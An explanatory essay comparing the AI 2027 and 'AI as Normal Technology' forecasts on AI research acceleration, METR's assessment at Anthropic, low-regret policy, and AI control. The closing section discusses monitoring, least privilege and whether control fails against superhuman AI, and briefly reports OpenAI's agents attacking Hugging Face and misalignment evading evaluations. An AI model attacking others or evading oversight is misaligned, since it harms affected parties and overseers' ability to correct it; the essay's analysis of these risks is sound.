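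The groups also focus on different adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the enormous cost, as an example of how institutions hold technology back. The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, and says the adopters who matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It also argues that an AI company with superintelligence could use it to clear other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. This assumes that a company could get that far without slow feedback from outside, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

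### How far can automated research speed up?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do the tasks that fill 90 of them ten times faster than people can. Those tasks now take 9 days and the rest still take 10, so the project takes 19 days and goes about 5.3 times faster. Even if the AI did its tasks instantly, the other 10 days of human work would remain, so the project could go at most 10 times faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the general case. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

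| Share of the work AI can do | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

While people still do half the work, even an instantaneous AI system would only raise the speed-up from 1.8x to 2x. The maximum speed-up rises steeply only when AI takes over the last human tasks. This is why both groups could sign the forecast, published in Asterisk, that research would speed up only moderately before strong AGI.

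The two groups disagree about the bottom row of the table. AI 2027 predicts that AI companies will reach it. With no human step left, the pace would depend only on how good and how fast the AI systems were, and each generation would improve the next. AI 2027 predicts a steep but continuous rise rather than a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also predicts a gradual increase in automation, so the groups agree that progress will be continuous but disagree about how steep it will get.

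Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the 100% depends on which steps of AI development are counted. An AI company might automate everything its researchers do, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results. But a training run that needs six weeks on a given set of chips will take six weeks, whoever designed it. Collecting real-world data also takes time, as does deploying a product and finding out how it fails. If these steps are counted, AI has not sped up 100% of the process, even when human researchers have nothing left to do.

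For this reply to work, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that slow outside steps will make up a large share of the process, not just that some will remain. By the same formula, if those steps make up 5% of the process, the speed-up is limited to 20-fold, which would fit ten years of progress into six months and be too fast to call normal. To limit the speed-up to 2-fold, the outside steps would have to make up half of the process.

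AI 2027 makes this bottleneck milder by adding the contributions of computing power and algorithms, which it treats as roughly equal. If algorithms improve ten times faster and computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress speeds up by the average of 10 and 1, or 5.5, close to the fivefold speed-up in the story. But if each improvement had to wait for experiments that took up half the time, progress could at most double in speed. In reality, computing power matters in both ways, since a bigger computer makes a better model directly and also lets researchers test more ideas.

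The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, and AI can add to the list. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They responded by building tools to monitor the agents, a job that hardly existed before. Each person still produced more than before, so the bottleneck reduced the gain but didn't cancel it.

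### How much do benchmark scores reveal about real work?

People often use benchmarks to estimate how much of the work AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't accurately measure the real-world abilities they are taken to measure. SWE-Bench, for example, gives a system a description of a fault in existing software and a way to check the repair. A software engineer also has to work out what users need, decide which faults matter and deal with the consequences of a hasty fix. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect a superhuman score to mean that AI can start replacing engineers.

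AI 2027 accepts that the gap is important but considers it smaller. It gives particular weight to RE-Bench and HCAST as evidence of how close AI research is to automation. HCAST is a collection of software tasks that METR has also given to people. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can complete by how long they take people.

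By August 2026 the AI 2027 side had become more critical of this measure. Lifland and colleagues wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough, and people disagreed sharply about whether the trend would steepen. Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues began forecasting from how much AI helps engineers code at work. This brought them somewhat closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on method, but hardly at all on conclusions.

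In November METR tested the gap more directly by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

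The likely reason is how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This method works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear, so there is no quick score to learn from. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the result did not surprise him.

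This is better evidence for his side than another unsaturated benchmark would be, because designing a useful experiment takes something close to the research taste that AI 2027's automated researchers must acquire. It suggests that AI still can't do some of the work inside the laboratory, even apart from the slow steps outside it. But one round of tests doesn't show how fast AI is improving, and the AI 2027 authors could reply that its coding ability looked much the same a few years ago.

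### Is self-improvement the real disagreement?

The two groups disagree about which of their disagreements matters most. The AI Futures Project calls recursive self-improvement its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. It expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years of 2025 and to produce models so capable that current arguments about what AI can't do become irrelevant. Scott Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay hardly discussed it.

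Narayanan and Kapoor said in September 2025 that their view did not depend on whether AI could recursively improve itself, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the system's design. They also thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and they had found more unsolved research problems in the way than they had realised.

The dispute over forecasting shows why the two sides keep misunderstanding each other. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Enormous amounts of calculation help in chess, but they think a good team with simple software can already predict an election nearly as well as the evidence allows, and that the rest is chance. If they are right, an AI that redesigned itself a hundred times would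 gain little power in such fields. Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this irrelevant because they count tools and training as part of human ability, and they expect AI to improve that ability.

Their position on self-improvement is less settled than the phrase "not a crux" suggests. A footnote in the joint statement repeats their concession that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. If learning that it had begun should make them less confident, the question matters at least a little to their conclusion.

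Narayanan gave the exception more prominence in his July 2026 keynote in Seoul, where he called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, with recursive self-improvement as his example. He takes self-improvement seriously but isn't very worried about it, since he doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to end everyone's jobs at once. He does expect future jobs to be radically different, so he wants people to build skills that complement AI, such as judgement and taste. He advised against trying to get rich before one's skills lose their value, as he sees many people in Silicon Valley doing, because if AI turns out to amplify people's abilities, they will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to develop them.

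The September 2025 article applied the framework even to AI that improves itself, while the keynote lists self-improvement as something that might make the framework stop applying. Both can be true if self-improvement comes in degrees and only an extreme form overcomes the limits outside the laboratory. But the exception is hard to apply because it is worded as a "discontinuity". AI 2027 expects an intelligence explosion to follow a smooth curve, so people living through the event that would refute Narayanan might never notice a break.

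### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far about automated research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team also saw staff surveys and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

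METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI, a research organisation. It combines results from many tests, most with checkable answers, into one score. The score for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year and then began to rise by about 29, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

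| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The last row more than halves the extra speed. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The evidence for acceleration also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace; only the internal models rule that out.

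Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models were already in use for much of METR's baseline period, so they don't explain a later doubling well, but some other new method could have had a similar effect. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Its guess of 80% for AI's share is for October 2026, and it calls that figure substantially uncertain.

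METR said Anthropic's redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on missing evidence, but it warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The missing material includes the evidence against training compute as the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, which is the finding that bears most directly on the dispute between the two groups. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, so outsiders can't check this finding.

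There is some reason to do so, because the redactions had hidden a similar figure before. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

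Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

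METR had reasons to look beyond employees' self-reports. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Code output is also an unreliable measure. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025, but admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a July note, METR (2026) suggested two reasons: AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function, and much of the extra code may be for work that nobody would have thought worth doing before.

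### How the AI 2027 side reads the assessment

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by 1.7. This fits METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index estimate is about 0.7. They calculate that AI 2027 predicted this much acceleration from AI would not come until five months later. Progress is therefore ahead of the scenario on this measure, although the team's own grades in August put overall progress behind it.

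They stress that speeding up progress by a given factor is a bigger change than making staff more productive by the same factor, and the bottleneck formula shows why. If researchers' own work made up half the time a project took, they would have to work 5.7 times as fast to make the whole project go 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold labour speed-up as one where a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have its technical staff get four hours of work done in every hour. The article considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had produced a speed-up that large. So either researchers' work makes up more than half of the process, or AI has also reduced the time spent on experiments, or the 1.7 figure is too high.

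Others who accept METR's estimate draw similar conclusions. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median arrival of superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows AI down. Jurkovic also worked on the METR tests in which models failed to design a single useful evaluation, so it is possible to take both the estimate and those failures seriously and still expect the remaining weakness to disappear soon.

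Narayanan and Kapoor could accept METR's estimate too. In September 2025 they wrote that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their framework, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. METR measured how fast models improve at well-specified tasks inside one company, while Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about what happens outside it. But the estimate counts against their statement that the field was nowhere near self-improvement. Anthropic says of full self-improvement, "We are not there yet", but a company that has doubled its pace largely with AI's help has at least begun part of the loop.

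### Anthropic's automation chart

Anthropic has also published a chart showing how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of AI automation has changed over time. The share at level 4 is rising, while level 5 remains at zero. Lifland and colleagues extended the trends and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also extended them and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and to come close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

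Narayanan thinks these readings of Anthropic's chart conflate six developments, each of which can happen without the next: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

Someone who delegates a task to AI may still have to specify it and check the result, as Anthropic's staff do when they try to keep up with their agents. Even when AI needs no help with any single task, people may still do the work between tasks. To Narayanan, Level 5 seems to mean full autonomy on a task. Citing software engineering as a precedent, he wouldn't expect most office jobs to change suddenly even if AI reached that level on every task.

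Even fully automating research might not speed up progress. Narayanan describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. People can count papers and experiments immediately but recognise real progress only in retrospect, so they end up pursuing what they can count. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use the same few models will tend to have similar ideas. His essay with Kapoor cites an analysis of more than a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research could suffer from conformity, but sees no sign that this has slowed the field so far. METR's estimate strengthens that reply, though a benchmark index is also a measure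 people can count immediately, so it may not capture real progress.

Self-improvement does not have to lead to an explosion in AI capability, either. Suppose AI systems double their own capability in a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings would, in theory, fit into five years. If each takes 20% more time because the easy improvements are gone, progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. METR reported no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but a year of acceleration is weak evidence of how long the tenth doubling would take.

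People who extend the lines on Anthropic's chart assume that its list of tasks covers the whole job, so nothing would be left for people to do at 100%. Narayanan expects that the most important human work will never appear on the list, because nobody can specify it well enough to call it a task. He also wants people to keep that work so they can see what the AI is doing and step in, and he would rather regulate a closed loop of self-improvement than let people lose that role. The chart can't show who is right because it counts only work that someone has already described as a task.

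## Why can people with opposite forecasts support the same policies?

People who disagree about whether AI will take over the last human tasks in research can still agree that AI companies should report accidents, because the reports would be useful in either case. If AI spreads slowly, they will help hospitals and banks see which products fail and how. If AI begins to improve itself, they may give a government its first sign that a company is losing control of its systems.

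A policy like this is a low-regret measure, meaning that it is worth having whichever forecast proves right. When the signatories turn from predictions to policy in the text that Asterisk published, they call many actions "sensible in any possible future world" and hope for laws that people can support whatever timeline they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the idea seven months earlier, in the last part of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

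### Four groups of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle the disagreement between people who fear superintelligence and people who don't, so they think policymakers can't wait for experts to agree. They don't expect compromise to work either, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. Limiting powerful AI to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates the market. Publishing models openly spreads power more widely, but it might also release a superintelligence.

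AI as Normal Technology recommends two principles for policymakers. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept. Robustness means preferring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

They think resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, fits these principles best. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compared four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution both require regulators to understand the dangers before anyone deploys the technology, which is hard with AI. Liability makes someone pay after the harm occurs, but its cause can be difficult to prove, and fear of lawsuits may discourage developers. Resilience means preparing early to limit damage that nobody can predict exactly, such as what might follow the theft of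 a powerful model.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups, most of which have counterparts in the joint statement:

| Group | Examples from the essay | Counterpart in the joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Broad societal resilience | Protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy | None |
| Technical and institutional prerequisites | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, AI literacy | Points 6, 8 and 9 |
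| Interventions that help in any future | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, encouraging defenders to adopt AI | Points 8, 10 and 11 |
| Measures that help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control | Competition, including open releases of models; wide access to AI for defence; several regulators instead of one | Part of point 10 at most |

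AI as Normal Technology calls the first three groups of policies in its table "no regret" policies and expresses the hope that people with widely different beliefs about AI could agree on them. The joint statement largely fulfils that hope. Its signatories endorse transparency, government expertise and protection for whistleblowers, and they leave out open releases and competition between regulators, which are in the fourth group. But they also leave out the free press and the labour market, which are in the first three, and their rule against letting AI control critical systems isn't in the table. In point 10 they welcome the spread of AI products and their use by defenders, which is close to the fourth group's policy of wide access for defence, but they don't ask anyone to publish a model's weights.

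Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the list themselves, so their signing the statement shows little about whether the two sides agree. The AI Futures Project's support is better evidence, and the project had already accepted incident reporting and international cooperation in its 2025 reply.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an analyst scores two policies in two possible worlds. In the gradual world, AI spreads as electricity did. In the fast world, AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people. The scores below are invented, and a score of zero means the policy is no better or worse than doing nothing. The last two columns show each policy's expected value, which is the average of its two scores, weighted by how likely each world is.

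| Policy | Gradual world | Fast world | Expected value if the fast world is 10% likely | Expected value if the fast world is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +2 | +19 | +3.7 | +12.2 |
| Ban on open-weight models | −6 | +15 | −3.9 | +6.6 |

Incident reporting is better than doing nothing in both worlds, so it is better whatever the probability of each. If *p* is the probability of the fast world, the ban is worth 15*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 21*p* − 6, which is positive only when *p* is above 6/21, or about 29%. Two people who put the chance of the fast world at 10% and 60% can agree on incident reporting without discussing those numbers, but they can't agree on the ban because only one of their estimates is above 29%.

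The two groups also disagree about the scores, so they could still disagree about policy even if they knew the exact value of *p*. The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend banning open-weight models while leaving companies' own models alone, since it expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open projects do. It would also give treaties and other usual forms of nonproliferation a positive score even in the gradual world, because it expects them to keep power less concentrated. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation could make catastrophe more likely, which might make its score in the fast world negative.

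People can call a policy low-regret without knowing how likely each forecast is, but they do need to know whether the policy would help or harm if each forecast came true. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it is uncertain whether AI policies will help or harm, as well as how much. It seems fairly safe to assume that incident reporting would help under either forecast, and this is at least plausible for most of the policies in their "no regret" groups.

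### Should governments use probabilities of catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor like arguments that don't depend on probabilities because they think nobody can estimate the probabilities of the worst outcomes well. They make this case most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter they later renamed AI as Normal Technology.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters have no comparable record or reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI, so they have to use their own judgement.

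Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, more than a hundred times what the most sceptical quarter of superforecasters gave.

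A forecaster's track record is almost no evidence of skill at predicting very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is equally good but never gives any event less than 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone with an excellent record could therefore still wrongly put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%.

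The difference between those numbers would matter a great deal to a government that multiplied them by billions of lives. At 1%, the expected loss is large enough to justify stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs to justify such a restriction to the people it affects, and that a guess expressed as a percentage can't do that. They do think forecasts of AI's economic effects or of progress on good benchmarks can be useful, because forecasters can build a relevant track record.

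Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, argues that governments face this kind of uncertainty all the time. Forecasters disagree widely even about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a less speculative risk than catastrophic misalignment. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prepare for AI to damage social trust, even though nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect it.

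Alexander's main example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated from the rapid spread of the virus in Wuhan, while the other thought predictions of a global disaster depended on too many unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof would have meant acting too late. Alexander concludes that being very unsure about a danger doesn't justify acting as if safety were certain.

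This criticism is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor's overall position, since they say governments shouldn't do nothing. But it does point to a problem with one of their rules. They want policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This rules out any policy that does net harm in the gradual world, as if the fast world had no chance of happening. The invented ban would fail because it is worth −6 in the gradual world, even if it were worth +15,000 in the fast one. A reader who commented on the AI as Normal Technology essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

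Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations would fail the reader's test. They advise policymakers to cautiously pursue open releases and the other measures in the last group, while admitting that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. That advice makes sense only if a superintelligence is unlikely enough, which is a judgement about probability even without a number. They can answer that a government needs a stronger reason to restrict people than to leave them free, and they do tell policymakers to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so changing course would come too late for models already released.

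### Other attempts at a shared agenda

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, looked for agreement about goals in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026). They argue that before humanity can enjoy the benefits of AI, people must be able to live alongside AI systems and still have a meaningful say in what happens, and competing powers must keep the world stable enough for anyone to build such an arrangement. Yuan (2026), in an introduction with the same title to a Chinese translation published by a Fudan University centre, emphasises that China and the United States share an interest in remaining able to determine their own futures.

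Almost everyone can accept goals this broad, but a legislature can't work out from them which laws to pass. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes research closer to the low-regret argument. The research examines which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears, and finds that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it comes.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the policy institute that analysed the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, went into much more detail. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, make 23 "low-regret" recommendations. They set five conditions for any policy:

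- It should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It should not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

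Much of Fist and colleagues' list overlaps with the joint statement, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. But they also recommend tighter export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, partly to give the United States more leverage over its competitors. That leverage could be useful even if AI research is never fully automated. Narayanan and Kapoor classify export controls as nonproliferation and expect them to do harm, so the two groups disagree about whether this policy is low-regret.

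The signatories of the joint statement share only the conclusions in its low-regret list, and each side keeps its own reasons for them. They therefore don't need a middle position between the two forecasts, the kind of mixture that Narayanan and Kapoor warned could become an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Someone mixing the forecasts might take from *AI 2027* the belief that a superintelligence could defeat any safeguard, and from *AI as Normal Technology* the belief that audits and restricted access will keep AI under control, but these can't both be true of the same system.

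Fist and colleagues suggest another way for opponents to agree. Governments could specify in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and act only if a company started doing them. Some opponents disagree mainly about whether AI will ever be capable of such research, and those who think it won't should expect the rule to have little effect on them.

### How much can low-regret measures achieve?

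People can support the same policy in name but want very different versions of it. The signatories all support independent audits, but they don't specify what auditors could see or what would happen to a company that failed. Whether a policy is low-regret can also depend on how strict it is. A duty to report serious accidents might be worth +2 in the gradual world, while a duty to report every wrong answer might be worth −3, because the paperwork would delay useful products. Fist and colleagues, for example, want AI companies to publish a great deal about how they use AI in research, but would legally require only the information related to managing risks. The joint statement lists policies without settling such details, which is a serious problem because most of the arguments will start when someone drafts the rules.

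A measure that both groups accept may also do too little if AI advances quickly. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches a pace of a year's algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a report that reached the government three days after an accident would be out of date by about five months of algorithmic progress. Incident reporting could still be worth +19 in such a world and fail to prevent most of the danger. Alexander accepts that both sides should do everything they agree on, but he wants governments to weigh the remaining trade-offs knowing that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

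Political attention is also limited. Suppose a stronger policy is worth −6 in the gradual world and +40 in the fast one, again with invented numbers. It beats doing nothing if the fast world is more than 13% likely, and it beats incident reporting if the fast world is more than about 28% likely. The low-regret argument shows that incident reporting is better than nothing, but if a legislature has time for only one bill, people have to argue about probabilities again to choose between the two policies.

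Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the easy measures will be very hard to achieve, and that if governments can't manage them, there is little hope for the radical ones. This is convincing when the radical measures depend on the easy ones. A government that can't find out what AI companies are doing can't enforce limits on them, so people who want strong action have good reason to want reporting and technical expertise first.

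It is less convincing as a prediction about politics, because a disaster could make a radical law popular while modest ones are still waiting for a vote. Fist and colleagues fear that an unprepared government would respond to public anger with a crude measure, such as the ban on new AI data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed. Such a ban would slow AI research but also stop people from using new computing power to solve other problems.

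## What do both groups say about relying on AI systems that may be misaligned?

Most of the low-regret measures in the joint statement need a government to act, but AI companies and their customers could start following points 6 and 7 today. The signatories agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that current AI systems should not control anything critical on their own. They disagree about whether people could keep a very capable system under control without solving alignment first. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both groups of signatories had to explain why.

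### Treating every system as possibly misaligned

In point 6, Kapoor and colleagues predict that AI systems will stay misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. A good score on a safety test is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. They advise people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, never to give one enough power for its misalignment to cause a catastrophe, and not to rely on alignment as the last or only line of defence.

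Someone can think today's models mostly behave well and still oppose giving any of them sole control of important systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

The signatories all want more investment in alignment research, and give four examples:

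- *Chain-of-thought monitorability* is the degree to which people can spot bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.
- *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computations, to find out how it produces its answers.
- *Scalable oversight* means ways of supervising AI whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided.
- *The science of generalization* is the study of how a model's training affects its behaviour in situations it wasn't trained on.

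### Can control work without alignment?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two extreme ways of keeping AI safe. One is to align a model and let it make the safety decisions. The other is to have a person approve everything it does, which loses most of the benefit of automation and tends to lead the person to approve actions without checking them. They prefer methods between these extremes, many of them borrowed from cybersecurity and safety engineering.

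A company could set up safeguards for an AI agent that pays its invoices without knowing whether the agent is honest. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires, the agent could prepare payments but not change a supplier's bank details. Monitoring would alert a person to an unusual payment. A fail-safe would hold all payments if the monitoring broke down, and a day's delay would let someone cancel a mistaken payment. Auditors would test all these safeguards before the company used them and regularly afterwards.

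Narayanan and Kapoor also think a model often lacks the information to make safety decisions itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user will use it for marketing or phishing. To tell, it would need a lot of the user's personal data, and that access would violate the principle of least privilege and create a new target for thieves. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can look for it by inspecting a model's internals and using other AI systems.

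AI 2027 agrees that control works for weaker systems. In its scenario, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But AI 2027 expects control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Alexander explains why in the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, using a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. Ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders know who some of their friends are, attackers spend less than a state would, and no hacker can overturn the legal system. Spy agencies can't assume all of this. The CIA, for example, has to worry that its own employees may be Russian spies, however good its computer security is. Alexander compares Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy to using a secure web connection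 against Mossad, and his own side's to making sure Mossad doesn't want to kill you.

The analogy assumes that AI will be as far ahead of its overseers as Mossad is ahead of a private citizen. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this because they don't expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Alexander accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as they expect, so this is largely the earlier disagreement about capability.

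Even if the gap becomes that large, the analogy gives less guidance than it seems to. Spy agencies vet their staff, but they also restrict what each employee can see, because vetting sometimes fails. Making sure that Mossad doesn't want to kill you is good advice only if you know how to do it, and the signatories themselves say that nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

### What counts as a critical system?

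The heading of point 7 rules out AI making "important decisions" or controlling critical systems, but the text below it rules out only *autonomous* control by *current* AI. The signatories give data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making as extreme cases but don't define "critical", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a hospital or a power grid.

Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* notes that people generally don't leave human safety entirely to computers. In aviation, computer failures have grounded whole fleets, but flying has a good safety record this century because pilots and ground staff can act when the computers fail. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly cite nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic tools do the work that requires superhuman speed and people control the rest. By this reasoning, a company could heavily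 automate a critical system as long as someone could notice a failure and take over in time.

AI companies may soon fail that test. Kokotajlo told the Senate that if they automate their research, their human staff will be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, and will depend on AI-written explanations to understand what is going on. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the model's explanations. Staff in that position could keep their formal authority but approve the AIs' work without properly checking it. Full automation of AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic are openly pursuing, would be hard to reconcile with point 7.

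The heading and the text lead to different answers about the use of AI in government. The AI Futures Project cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also recounts the suspicion that AI supplied the formula for that year's US tariffs. Four popular models recommended the same formula when asked, although the government denies using AI. If an official copied a formula from a chatbot, the text would allow it because the official hasn't given the chatbot autonomous control, but the heading would not, because the chatbot has more or less made an important decision.

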